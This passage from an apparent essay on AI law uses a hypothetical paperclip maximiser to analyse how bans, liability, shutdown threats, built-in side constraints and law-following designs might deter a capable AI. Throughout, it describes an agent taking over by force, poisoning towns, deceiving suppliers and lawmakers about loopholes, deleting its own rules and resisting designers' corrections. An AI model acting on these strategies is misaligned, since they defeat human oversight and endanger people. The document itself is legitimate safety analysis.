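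*How to Count AIs* considers the objection that A-corps would gradually disempower people, and accepts that AIs might come to control much of the economy. It replies that the returns from automating human labour have to go somewhere, and that people could still vote and regulate. This is reassuring only if votes remain independent of wealth, and Hoel's point about election spending gives us reason to doubt that. Salib and Goldstein similarly expect people to withdraw the rights if AI systems did something frightening. People might do so after a failed coup, but a long run of lawful purchases might never frighten them.

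*The Rights Monster* recommends that humans keep control over AI systems and that every AI be registered. This is hard to combine with Salib and Goldstein's proposal. Under their scheme, an agent prefers peace because it can count on keeping what it earns and spending it on its own goal. If a human can overrule it at any time, it can't count on that, and $T$ falls back towards 100. The security that would persuade the agent to keep the peace would also let it grow beyond anyone's control.

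Without a rights scheme, people have to keep the example agent's chance of success below 0.1. A rights scheme lets them accept a chance as high as 0.5, but it also gives the agent money to raise that chance. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is the better choice if AI systems' chance of success will pass 0.1 whatever anyone does, and Hoel and Aguirre's is better if human control can keep it below that level.

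## What a law against a specific act changes

People who don't want to give an agent property, and who doubt they can control it, might forbid the acts they fear most. A maximiser doesn't value obeying a ban for its own sake, so we can work out the ban's effect by adding up consequences, much as economists do for ordinary crime.

### The law as a "bad man" sees it

In his 1897 address *The Path of the Law*, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wants to know only the law to look at it as a bad man does. The bad man doesn't share his neighbours' morals, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail as much as they do. To him, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make him suffer if he does a certain thing. He sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same size on the same act.

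A paperclip maximiser resembles this man, except that it doesn't dislike jail itself. Being locked in a cell with plenty of wire and a machine for bending it would be no punishment. To predict how the agent will react to a sanction, we have to estimate how many paperclips it would lose.

Holmes thought that practising law tends to make people good citizens. He used the bad man to separate what courts will do from what is right, not to claim that people obey the law only out of fear. He also assumed that courts can enforce their decisions. People consult lawyers, he says, because the public force is "so much stronger than themselves", and a statute that nobody could enforce would be "empty words". It isn't safe to assume that a very capable agent would have reasons other than fear to obey the law, or that courts could enforce their decisions against it.

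The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a paper he first published in 1968, put a similar idea into a formula. A person commits an offence if he expects more utility from it than from using his time and resources in other ways. Suppose that an offence brings a gain $G$, that the chance of conviction is $q$, and that the sanction is equivalent to losing $S$. The expected utility of the offence is then

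$$q\,U(G-S) + (1-q)\,U(G).$$

A maximiser that simply counts paperclips has no attitude to risk, so for this agent the formula reduces to $G - qS$. A ban costs it the chance of conviction times the sanction. If its best lawful course is worth $T$, the ban deters the offence when

$$qS > G - T.$$

Becker holds that criminals differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motivation. But he also allows for a person's "willingness to commit an illegal act", which education might reduce. A maximiser has no reluctance to do something simply because it is illegal. This limits what we can learn about it from evidence on human offenders, such as the studies of seven American felonies that Becker cites. Those studies found fewer offences where conviction was more likely and where punishments were heavier. The likelihood of conviction usually had the larger effect.

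Becker takes this last finding as a sign that offenders like risk. If they were indifferent to it, doubling the sanction would deter them exactly as much as doubling the chance of conviction. A government could then save money on police by convicting very few offenders and punishing them extremely heavily. That policy would work on a maximiser only if it had enough to lose.

### One ban, worked through

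The numbers in this example are invented. An agent wants ore, and buying it is worth 100 paperclips. A town stands on a large deposit, which the agent could dig up once the residents are gone. Clearing the town by poisoning its water supply is worth 400 paperclips, while cutting off its heating in midwinter is slower and worth 350. If no law prohibits either act, the agent poisons the water because that option is worth the most.

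Suppose the legislature bans poisoning water supplies. Police catch every offender, but the court can take only the 200 paperclips that the agent owned beforehand, because the agent has already moved the 400 new ones out of reach. Poisoning still leaves the agent 200 ahead, twice what it would gain by buying ore, so the ban fails even with perfect policing. If the court could also recover the 400, the agent would end up 200 worse off, and poisoning would no longer be worth it.

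Suppose instead that the sanction is a loss of 1,000 and police catch half of all offenders. The expected penalty is 500, which makes poisoning worth −100. Any chance of conviction above 0.3 would make poisoning worse than buying ore.

The agent cuts off the heating, which the law doesn't cover, instead of buying ore. Buying ore becomes the best option only when cutting off the heating also carries an expected loss above 250. The table shows what each option is worth under different laws.

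| Law | Buy ore | Poison water | Cut off heating | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 100 | 400 | 350 | Poison water |
| Both acts banned; certain loss of 200 | 100 | 200 | 150 | Poison water |
| Poisoning banned; half a chance of losing 1,000 | 100 | −100 | 350 | Cut off heating |
| Both banned; same sanction, but only one in five caught for cutting off heating | 100 | −100 | 150 | Cut off heating |
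| Both banned; half a chance of losing 1,000 for either | 100 | −100 | −150 | Buy ore |

The ban on poisoning alone would reduce poisonings, but it would help the residents only if the substitute act killed fewer of them. The agent picks the next best act for making paperclips without comparing death tolls, so the substitute could easily be deadlier.

Becker allows for this kind of substitution among human offenders. How often someone commits one offence depends partly on the chance of conviction and the punishment for competing offences, and he cites evidence that offenders do switch between offences. A law against one act therefore has to be judged together with the laws on acts that could replace it.

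### An offender with too little to lose

The ban that could take only 200 is an example of what lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses parties who cannot fully pay for the harm they might cause. Someone who owns $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Shavell's larger example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million deciding whether to build a nuclear plant, where an accident could cause billions of dollars of damage.

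Suppose a plant would bring a company $2 million in profit but has a one in a hundred chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, so the company shouldn't build it. But the company can lose only the $100 million it has, so its own expected loss is $1 million and it builds the plant.

In Shavell's model, a party with very few assets takes no care under strict liability, where it must pay for any accident it causes. The negligence rule, which excuses anyone who took proper care, can work better. Suppose a company with assets of 80 could cause an accident that does 200 of harm. A safety valve costs 6 and cuts the chance of the accident from 10% to 5%. Under strict liability, the valve saves the company 5% of 80, or 4, so the company doesn't fit it. Under the negligence rule, fitting the valve removes the company's liability. That saves 10% of 80, or 8, so the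 company fits it.

This result is about accidents, but it is also useful against deliberate harm. A rule that frees an agent from all liability if it meets a clear standard can influence the agent even when it couldn't pay for the harm. But someone has to know what standard to set and be able to check that the agent has met it.

Shavell considers several other remedies: making risky parties buy insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets, extending liability to whoever controls them, regulating safety in advance, and using prison. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), a later paper, Shavell finds that compulsory insurance tends to encourage care when insurers can observe it and to discourage it when they can't. Asset requirements can keep out parties who should be allowed to operate.

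AI systems could make the problem much worse if the law let them act through limited-liability companies. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper on this by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. He points out that an AI entity would be almost free to create, so its owner could split its business among many entities that each hold very little money. Requiring each entity to hold some capital would then achieve little. The agent in our example could put 5 of its 200 into a new company and have it poison the water. If the court could reach only the company's assets, the agent would lose 5 instead of 200.

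Zucca also notes that many such entities would run on the same underlying model, so one defect could cause harm through all of them at once. Insurers then couldn't offset some entities' bad years with others' good ones. The developer would have the decisive influence over the defect, but under current rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm. Zucca compares the developer to a lender that packages its loans and passes the risk to others. Regulators make such lenders keep at least 5% of the risk, for a somewhat different reason. Zucca calculates that developers would take efficient care only if they kept nearly all the losses that the entities' owners couldn't pay, and the full harm if nobody could observe their safety work.

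He proposes adding up the liability of all entities under common control and making developers pay for harm from defects in their models, with enough capital set aside. He warns against copying the insurance rule that a firm should stay solvent with 99.5% probability, because that rule can leave almost no incentive to prevent rare failures that affect every entity at once.

This would deal sensibly with most accidents, and it would stop the new-company trick. It wouldn't help with an agent whose total assets are too small, since the assets of all the companies it controls still total 200. No developer could set aside enough capital to pay for the deaths of millions of people either.

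### An agent that expects to be switched off

Shutdown seems a better sanction for an agent with few assets, because it stops the agent from making anything more. Suppose our agent would make another 1,000 paperclips if it kept running. A 50% chance of shutdown then reduces its expected output by 500 paperclips, which is enough to deter poisoning.

But this assumes that an agent that obeys the law will keep running, and Salib and Goldstein argue that it often won't. If people already plan to shut the agent down, a threat to punish it "adds no marginal disincentive".

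In the example, if the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that its owner will switch it off however well it behaves, its future is worth only 100 paperclips. A 50% chance of losing that future reduces the expected value of poisoning by only 50 paperclips, to 350. Buying ore is worth 100, so the same ban with the same police no longer deters the agent.

Salib and Goldstein's argument fully holds only for an agent that is certain it will be switched off. In the example, the ban still deters poisoning if a law-abiding agent's chance of shutdown is below 40%, because half the expected value of its future is then above 300. Some owners might keep a useful but imperfect system for years, so that system would have a future to lose by breaking the ban.

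The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would give AI systems more to lose, so the threat to withdraw those rights could work as a sanction.

Even an agent with a secure future can end up with nothing left to lose. If robbery and murder carry the same sentence, a robber has no legal reason to spare a witness. Likewise, once an AI system has done something for which people will certainly delete it, it has no legal reason to avoid doing worse. Lawmakers can avoid this by keeping heavier sanctions for worse acts. But if deletion is the heaviest sanction, they would have to punish everything less serious than mass harm more mildly, which would be hard to accept if that included killing one person.

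### An act that removes the police

In Becker's formula, the police and courts determine the chance of conviction. An act of mass harm can lower that chance, because the victims may include everyone who would have investigated it. Salib and Goldstein make this point about a promise between humans and AIs not to attack each other, and it applies equally to a ban. Holmes's bad man worries about the courts because he can't overpower them, and an agent that could would have less reason to worry.

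A ban can still matter if the attempt might fail. In the earlier example, peace yielded $T = 100$, successful force $W = 1000$ and failure $F = 0$, so force was worthwhile if its probability of success exceeded $(T-F)/(W-F)$, or 0.1. If success removes the police, a legal sanction applies only after failure, so it lowers $F$ and leaves $W$ unchanged. A court that could take the 200 paperclips an agent already had would lower $F$ to −200 and raise the threshold to 300/1,200, or 0.25. If failure also prevented the agent from making a further 1,000 paperclips, the threshold would be 1,300/2,200, or about 0.59.

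Human law could still influence a maximiser planning to overthrow human authority, depending on how confident it was of winning. A sanction could easily stop one that gave itself an even chance of success. Even heavy sanctions matter less as its confidence grows, and none would deter an agent that was sure of winning.

The law works better against earlier steps, while there are still police to enforce it. Governments forbid people to build biological weapons as well as to use them, and they punish attempts and conspiracies. If an agent needs several months to prepare, a ban on preparation could provide many chances to catch it while it is still weak. But preparation can look like ordinary business. Thousands of harmless firms buy laboratory equipment and rent computers every day, so a ban has to describe the dangerous cases quite precisely, and a precise description will miss some of them.

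### Why lists of banned acts leave gaps

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI whose programmers try to correct a bad goal by adding penalties. The goal is human happiness, and at first the AI tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise a list of drugs, and it looks for a new drug not on the list. When they penalise giving people any such drug by force, it considers building a separate machine to do it, then paying humans to do it, and then advertising heroin so that people will take it voluntarily.

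After another patch, the AI goes back to the rubbish and all seems well. It then becomes clever enough to prevent further changes, and notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

Arbital expects an AI that searches for whatever best serves its goal to keep moving to the nearest option that isn't penalised when there are too many options for anyone to list and the programmers can't state exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses has few enough squares that you could forbid an AI to play in the centre and be sure no other square was just like it. Chess has far too many moves to list, but programmers can define winning exactly, so they don't need endless patches.

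The Arbital entry is about penalties inside an AI's goal, but a legal ban imposed from outside faces the same difficulty. The entry mentions that people and firms often respond to a ban by doing something that falls just outside its wording, although it warns that human obedience to law is a poor analogy for how an algorithm behaves.

Economists have a more general explanation for such gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's reward function with a contract. An ideal contract would specify what each side should do in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation, thinking through even the foreseeable ones takes time and money, and some facts can't be proved in court. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the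 crop or the peas arrive rotten.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a boat-racing game as an example of the same problem in AI. OpenAI rewarded an AI system for points, and it learned to circle and collect them without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such mistakes are routine and largely unavoidable, even with careful design.

They also describe how private knowledge makes contracts incomplete. Someone who knows of a situation the contract doesn't cover may keep quiet, because mentioning it would weaken their position. Similarly, if lawmakers asked a maximiser to review a draft ban on poisoning, and it had already thought of cutting off the heating instead, it would have a reason to praise the draft and not mention the gap.

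Human contracts work fairly well despite their gaps because courts and customs supply terms that the parties left out. If the peas arrive rotten, a judge will find a breach even if the contract never mentioned freshness. Judges can do something similar with statutes, so even an act that no statute names carries some legal risk. In our example, suppose a court might treat cutting off the heating as a kind of poisoning, with the same sanction of 1,000 and the same 50% chance of conviction. The agent would prefer buying ore only if the chance of the court reading the statute this way were above 50%. Criminal courts are generally reluctant to stretch a statute this far, because people should be able to know in advance what is a crime.

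Legislatures can forbid killing without listing every method. A murder law covers killing by poison, by cold and by methods nobody has thought of yet. A ban on a result is therefore much harder to avoid than a ban on a method. Descriptions of AI systems exploiting gaps in the law sometimes leave this out.

A law against killing shifts much of the difficulty to proof. A court has to connect the death to the agent, and an agent that looks for the best option still open to it will favour deaths that are hard to trace. Some harms are also hard to define as a specific act. A company that buys up farmland until people can't afford food may not have killed anyone in the legal sense, and gradually taking control of an economy through lawful purchases isn't a crime.

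Arbital suggests approving a limited set of options instead of allowing everything that isn't on a blacklist. The law does this for medicines, which companies usually can't sell until a regulator approves them. This approach makes the person who wants to do something new responsible for foreseeing the harm it could do. But it also blocks many harmless things, and it relies on being able to stop anyone who acts without approval.

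In a discussion below the entry, a commenter agrees that a goal patched with penalties "looks totally doomed", so he expects sensible people to build AI systems in some other way. A legislature facing a finished maximiser can't redesign it and can only change the consequences of the agent's acts. It can, however, regulate the people who build such systems and the people who deal with them.

### How a ban works through other people

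The analysis so far assumes that the agent could poison a town without help. An agent of moderate ability would need people to sell it the poison, transport it, rent it a warehouse and lend it money. The ban can deter these people because they have assets and reputations to lose and can be sent to prison. Most of them would also not want to help poison a town, whatever the penalty.

Suppose the plan needs the help of three firms, and once poisoning is illegal each is independently as likely to refuse as to help. If a single refusal leaves the agent with nothing, the plan has a one in eight chance of working and is expected to yield 400/8 = 50 paperclips. Buying ore yields 100, so the ban deters the agent even if nobody can punish the agent.

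This depends on what happens after a refusal. If a firm declines and doesn't report the request, the agent loses nothing by asking. It can try the three firms first and buy ore if any of them refuses, which is worth 50 + 7/8 × 100 = 137.5, so it will try. If the firm reports the request, and the report prevents the agent from buying ore, the agent won't ask. A duty to report suspicious orders may therefore achieve more than a heavier sentence for the agent.

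Holmes can think of only two ways it matters to the bad man whether the law calls a payment a penalty or a tax. One is that a contract to do something the law prohibits is itself unlawful. He calls this rule "somewhat insignificant", and it probably was for a man who could commit the prohibited act himself. It matters more to an agent that acts mainly by paying others, because anyone it hires for a prohibited act would be unable to sue for their wages.

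Salib and Goldstein give this kind of law more weight than their remark about punishment might suggest. They say that law coordinates millions of people around shared expectations, so lawyers, judges, police and even soldiers normally do what it requires. They consider the objection that law only reflects the interests of those who follow it. Some scholars of international relations believe this about states, and the legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that neighbours in close-knit communities often settle disputes without the law. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI companies and police, unlike states, work under a government, and that informal customs are a poor substitute for law among strangers in a large economy. They don't claim that law can maintain every arrangement regardless of incentives.

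An agent can weaken this protection by deceiving its suppliers. It might order the ingredients separately, so that no seller knows what they are for, or set up a firm that appears to treat drinking water. It could also produce its own supplies. A ban on helping the agent has less effect when it depends on fewer people, and an agent with its own mines, factories and power stations might need nobody. Such bans therefore work best while an agent is still weak, which is also when its preparations are easiest to interrupt.

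Laws can also remove options directly. Becker notes that prison reduces crime partly because people can't commit most offences while they are in it. Similarly, an AI system that its owner has suspended can't poison a town, whether or not it fears suspension. If a law stops firms from making a poison, an agent can't buy or steal it from them. These measures don't need to influence the agent's reasoning, so they work even on an agent that no sanction would deter, as long as it can't get round them by force or fraud.

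### Laws about which systems people build

A law can act even earlier, by influencing what kind of agent exists. Salib and Goldstein mention forbidding people to create capable, misaligned systems until there are ways to make them safe. They say such a rule "might be wise, if feasible", but doubt that it is feasible, for political, strategic and practical reasons. The rule is attractive for the paperclip problem because it applies to people, who are not maximisers and can understand what a law is for.

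The developers may still have too little to lose. Shavell's electricity company was run by people, and it took excessive risks because the damage it could cause was larger than its assets. The same could be true of any company whose AI system might cause mass harm. This is a reason to prefer rules that apply before harm happens. But Shavell says safety regulation works only as well as the regulator can design it, and it doesn't make a firm pay for the risk that remains once it has followed the rules.

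California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is a cautious step in this direction. It covers developers of AI models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and places its most extensive duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the Act protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic danger.

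The Act mainly makes trouble easier to discover. It doesn't forbid anyone to build a maximiser. Among other incidents, developers must report a model deceiving them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In our example, such reports could raise the chance of catching an agent before it acts, but only if the developer notices the deception first.

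The penalties are small for these companies. A large developer may have to pay up to $1 million for a violation, which is 0.2% of $500 million. If it could save $20 million by skipping a safety test it had promised to run, a single penalty wouldn't deter it, even if the state was certain to find out. The Act must therefore rely partly on developers' fear of bad publicity, on employees willing to speak up, and on developers who would rather obey the law.

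Like any list, it also has gaps. A model might trigger a report if it lied to its developer about its plans, or if it escaped control and injured someone. But a model that openly and lawfully accumulated money and computing power, and had not yet hurt anyone, would not trigger one.

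## Rules built into the agent's own choices

A law that others enforce changes the consequences of an agent's actions, but not how it chooses. Its designers can change how it chooses, and then the argument's premise about ranking is no longer true of it. The obvious change is to add a rule that the agent won't break for any number of paperclips. Philosophers have long argued about whether people should follow such rules, and most of the difficulties they found also apply to machines.

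### Not killing, and keeping killings to a minimum

The philosopher Robert Nozick called such rules "side constraints" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates the idea with a case in which W is about to murder X, Y and Z, and A can prevent this only by killing B, who has done nothing wrong. Nozick holds that A may not kill B. The rule against murder limits A's own actions but doesn't require A to minimise the total number of murders. Nozick called a theory that does require this a "utilitarianism of rights", according to course notes from the University at Buffalo.

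Many people find the constraint paradoxical, since anyone who thinks murder is terrible should presumably want fewer murders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reasoning assumes murder is wrong because of its bad results, and that we can add up those results across people. Nozick rejects both ideas. A person may accept a painful operation for her own later health, but B gets nothing in return when X, Y and Z survive.

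Nozick leaves open whether a constraint might give way to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror". *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) accuses him of sliding from the claim that constraints hold to some extent to the claim that they hold entirely. This criticism matters less for a paperclip maker than for a moral theory, because the machine's designers could allow an exception when millions of lives are at stake and still allow none for making paperclips.

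They also have a practical reason to prefer a constraint. If an agent tries to minimise killings by anyone, a criminal can get it to kill one person by credibly threatening to kill two.

In symbols, let $C$ be the set of plans in which the agent itself never breaks the rule, $N$ the number of times it breaks the rule, and $k$ a fixed penalty. An agent with a side constraint chooses

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi \in C} \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi],$$

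while an agent with a penalty chooses

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}[U - kN \mid \pi].$$

If $N$ counts everyone's violations instead of only the agent's, the penalty becomes a goal of minimising violations.

Suppose five men are each about to murder someone, and the agent can stop them only by killing a bystander. It will make 100 paperclips if it doesn't intervene and 90 if it does. On another day, nobody else is planning a murder, but the agent could make 5,000 paperclips instead of 100 by killing a landowner. The table shows what it does if the penalty is 1,000.

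| Rule about killing | Kills one to stop five murders? | Kills one for 5,000 paperclips? |
|---|---|---|
| Side constraint | No | No |
| Penalty for each killing of its own | No (−910 against 100) | Yes (4,000 against 100) |
| Penalty for each killing by anyone | Yes (−910 against −4,900) | Yes (4,000 against 100) |

A larger penalty would save the landowner, but a large enough gain would outweigh that penalty too. The Earth contains roughly $2 \times 10^{24}$ kilograms of iron, enough for $2 \times 10^{27}$ paperclips weighing a gram each, or about $2.5 \times 10^{17}$ for each of eight billion people. If the agent could get all that iron by killing everyone, even a penalty of a trillion paperclips per death wouldn't stop it.

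The designers could set the penalty higher than the most the agent could ever gain, if they knew that amount. But the agent would then reject ordinary activities because of tiny risks. With a penalty of $2.5 \times 10^{17}$ paperclips, a one in a trillion chance of killing someone counts as a loss of 250,000 paperclips, so the agent would cancel a delivery of wire worth 1,000 paperclips.

An infinite penalty for killing is worse still. The agent would give up every paperclip it could ever make to reduce its chance of killing someone from one in a billion to one in two billion. This resembles the theories that Beckstead and Thomas call "infinity-obsessed" in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, which rank any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above any certain finite one.

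### How much risk counts as breaking the rule?

Risk is a problem for a true constraint as well, because someone has to decide which plans count as breaking it. If the rule excludes every plan that might kill someone, it may leave the agent with no plans at all, since any lorry it sends out could hit a pedestrian and even an idle mill can catch fire. Excluding only plans that are certain to kill would rule out almost nothing, because even a plan to poison the residents could fail if they noticed the poison in time. The designers therefore need a cut-off, $t$, and the agent may choose only plans whose chance of breaking the rule is at most $t$.

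Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise a problem for probability cut-offs. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and we can save them only by shooting him. We don't know whether he is doing it on purpose, and so whether he is innocent. Suppose we may shoot if the chance that he is innocent is at most 5%. Now suppose two such skiers threaten different groups, and each has a 4% chance of being innocent. The rule lets us shoot either one, but the chance that at least one is innocent is nearly 8%, so the rule seems to forbid shooting both.

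An agent that acts millions of times has this problem constantly. If each delivery has a one in ten million chance of killing someone and the cut-off is one in a million, every delivery passes. But a plan to make a million deliveries fails, because it has almost a 10% chance of killing someone. An agent that judges each delivery separately can therefore get any dangerous plan past the rule by cutting it into small enough pieces, while one that judges all its deliveries together has to stop after ten.

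Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, finds a related fault in theories that ignore improbable states of the world, because their verdicts depend on how we divide up the possibilities. A 2% chance of death looks serious, but we can also describe it as two hundred ways to die, each with a 0.01% chance that such a theory could ignore.

A bare cut-off has two further problems. Below it, the agent ignores how many people might die, so it accepts a one in two million chance of killing everyone on Earth as readily as the same chance of killing one person. The agent also has a reason to avoid learning about risks. If it inspects its lorries and finds worn brakes, its estimate of the risk may rise above the cut-off. It would then have to keep the lorries off the road, when it could have gone on delivering wire without the inspection.

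The best reply is to combine the two methods. The agent rules out any plan whose total risk over, say, a year is above the cut-off, and subtracts a penalty for whatever risk remains:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[U - kN \mid \pi] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(N \geq 1 \mid \pi) \leq t.$$

The cut-off rules out poisoning the town however much ore is under it. The penalty makes the agent prefer safer lorries and, if large enough, gives it a reason to check the brakes. The choice of $t$ and of a year is somewhat arbitrary, but so are the standards engineers use for dams and bridges. Nozick didn't think every risk violates someone's rights either. Reason's review of his book *Anarchy, State and Utopia* describes its chapter on risky acts and gives an example of a trivial one: standing on one foot on your own land, across from a neighbour's carefully tended rose bush.

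### Helpers, successors and later versions

An agent that is forbidden to kill could still pay someone else to do it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) quotes research on how people hand unethical work to others. They usually state the result they want and avoid asking how it was achieved, rather than telling the other person to break a rule. An agent could likewise tell a contractor to deliver the ore by Friday, or build a machine that has no rule against killing and give it the job.

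So the rule has to cover what the agent brings about through others. But it can't cover every death the agent could have prevented, because it would then become the goal of minimising killings again, and the agent would have to kill the bystander to stop the five murders. Criminal law offers a workable compromise, in which people are generally responsible for crimes they order or knowingly help with, but a shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife isn't responsible for everything the buyer does with it. Courts can also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which would deal with the agent that avoids asking its contractor questions. The rule can be stricter for machines the agent builds, and count whatever they do as the agent's own conduct.

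The agent might also delete the rule. Suppose the rule forbids it from poisoning the town but it is allowed to edit its own program. Editing the program doesn't poison anyone, and without the rule the agent would make 400 paperclips from the ore under the town, instead of 100 from ore it buys. If the rule applies only to the agent's current action, the agent will delete the rule and then poison the water.

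Here a penalty is more durable than a simple constraint. Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain that a paperclip maximiser will keep its goal because it predicts that a different goal would lead to fewer paperclips. An agent with a penalty for poisoning will keep the penalty for the same reason. It predicts that it would poison more people without the penalty, which is bad by its present standards. A constraint isn't part of what the agent is trying to achieve, so the agent doesn't have this reason to keep it.

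The designers can fix this by applying the rule to whole plans, including what later versions of the agent do. The agent would then reject a plan to delete the rule and poison a town, because the plan includes the poisoning. But it might also have to stop its designers from editing the rule, even to correct a mistake, if it thought the new version would permit something the old one forbids. The designers could exempt their own changes, but the agent would then gain by persuading them to relax the rule.

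Someone also has to interpret the rule. If the agent cuts off a town's heating and people die of cold, has it killed them? The agent can't judge this impartially if it stands to gain 250 extra paperclips from answering no. No definition of "kill" will settle every case in advance, so the agent could perhaps rely on courts, as people do.

### Making the law the rule

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that designers build AI agents to follow the law. A law-following AI is loyal to its owner but refuses to break the law for them, even when ordered to. They call the law a side constraint on this loyalty.

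O'Keefe and his co-authors don't think such an agent must obey every law, since central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, which lets people sue for harm, matter much more than the rule against jaywalking. They also leave open whether the agent may sometimes do things that it thinks might be illegal. Earlier writers generally assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can already read statutes and reason about them with some reliability.

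O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this agent with an "AI henchman", which is also loyal but obeys the law only when that serves its owner, like a drug smuggler who is careful to keep to the speed limit. They compare the henchman to Holmes's bad man, and the law-following agent to someone who takes what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view, accepting the law as a guide to what to do and not only as a forecast of punishment. Whether a machine can hold this attitude is controversial, but they only need it to behave as if it did.

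If the owner were liable for the agent's crimes, a henchman would avoid crimes that people could easily trace to its owner, but it might commit others and hide them even from the owner, who could then honestly deny knowing about them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who staffs a company with AI agents and doesn't supervise them, and says it may be hard to hold the founder responsible for what they do. Immunity rules often protect government officials and the state from being sued. O'Keefe and his co-authors therefore want agents to be designed to follow the law, in addition to liability, and would require proof of that design before anyone used an agent in sensitive government work.

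Building rules into an agent's own choices would mean placing legal duties on the AI itself. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical study of this proposal, identifies its central innovation as giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. The law against theft could therefore bind an agent that cannot own anything.

When the law is unclear, the agent could predict how a court would rule. It would have to ignore any chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon, since these can change the outcome of a case without changing what is legal. American federal judges already make similar predictions about how a state's highest court would rule when they apply unsettled state law. But this method doesn't help much with questions that are unlikely to reach a court, including many about the powers of government.

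Many crimes also depend on what the offender intended. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that we can't straightforwardly apply this idea to AI systems. O'Keefe and his co-authors assume for now that an AI breaks the law if a human who did something similar would probably be breaking it.

More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. According to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), some thought liability could be enough to control private companies. Others replied that companies insure themselves, so liability makes them safer only if insurers can price the risks accurately or reduce them. Insurers don't seem to have managed this in cybersecurity. Few participants disputed that liability would restrain a government's AI agents less than it restrains human officials.

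Another objection was that people don't want perfect obedience. Legislators write some rules on the assumption that police will rarely enforce them, and millions of perfectly obedient machines would make those rules much harsher. The proceedings accept that agents probably shouldn't follow many laws perfectly. This is sensible for speed limits, but somebody then has to decide which laws an agent may bend and how far. That brings back some of the weighing that a constraint was supposed to avoid.

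Designers would also have to decide whether an agent should follow the wording of a law or its purpose, and their decision would apply to every copy of the agent. O'Keefe and his co-authors worry that a single judge could change the behaviour of all law-following agents with one ruling. They suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country.

Some participants feared that treating the AI as the lawbreaker would draw attention away from the company that made it. Others thought it unworkable to give an AI duties without rights, because a fair trial might require a right to a lawyer and to an appeal. The proceedings largely accept the second point. A few participants preferred giving AI systems property rights, as Salib and Goldstein propose, and the proceedings treat this as a possible alternative if law-following AI doesn't arrive in time.

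Law-following AI might not arrive in time, because nobody yet knows how to make an AI follow any set of rules reliably. O'Keefe and his co-authors acknowledge this and add that current training methods often fail. Commercial pressure makes the problem harder. Each law an agent must obey limits what it can do for its owner, so they expect demand for "henchmen", agents that will break the law for their owners.

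Even a law-abiding paperclip maker could do great harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI systems do them at superhuman speed or scale. An agent that lawfully bought every farm, for example, could do harm that a person buying one farm would not. The agent would also benefit from weaker laws. It couldn't bribe legislators, but it could campaign to change the law, as companies do, and if it succeeded, it would be bound only by the weaker law.

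A commenter on *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, an early post about the idea, questioned whether the law adds anything. He argued that if a law is obviously good, an AI that follows human preferences will obey it anyway. The reply was that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it and pursue their own objectives. Both points seem right. We would need the law less if we could make an agent want what people want, but obedience to law would still be valuable in an agent whose goals had turned out wrong.

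### Caring about people

Designers could also change the agent's goal to include points for each resident of the town who stays alive. As in the Bit Universe, a large enough gain elsewhere outweighs the points lost when residents die.

Counting all deaths is still better in some ways than following a list of rules. The agent counts a death from cold just as it counts a death from poison, so it gains nothing by switching methods. It has a reason to check its brakes, to rescue people from a flood, and to keep caring about people when it edits itself. But because it counts all deaths, it would kill a bystander to save five others.

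What the agent values about people also matters. In the chapter on risk, Nozick suggests that we may sometimes cross another person's boundaries without consent if we compensate them fully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this by distinguishing liability rules, which let others take what someone owns if they make up the loss, from property rules, which require the owner's consent.

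Suppose a farmer's land is worth 300 paperclips to her and 1,000 to the agent. If the agent only has to protect her welfare, it can take the land and give her goods worth 300, and by its reckoning it has done her no harm. If it must respect her ownership, it has to ask, and she can demand 900 or refuse to sell at any price. Nozick admits that a system of taking and compensating uses people as means.

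The difference is smaller for killing, since nobody can compensate the dead. But an agent that valued people's lives and welfare and gave no weight to their choices might confine everyone indoors to keep them safe.

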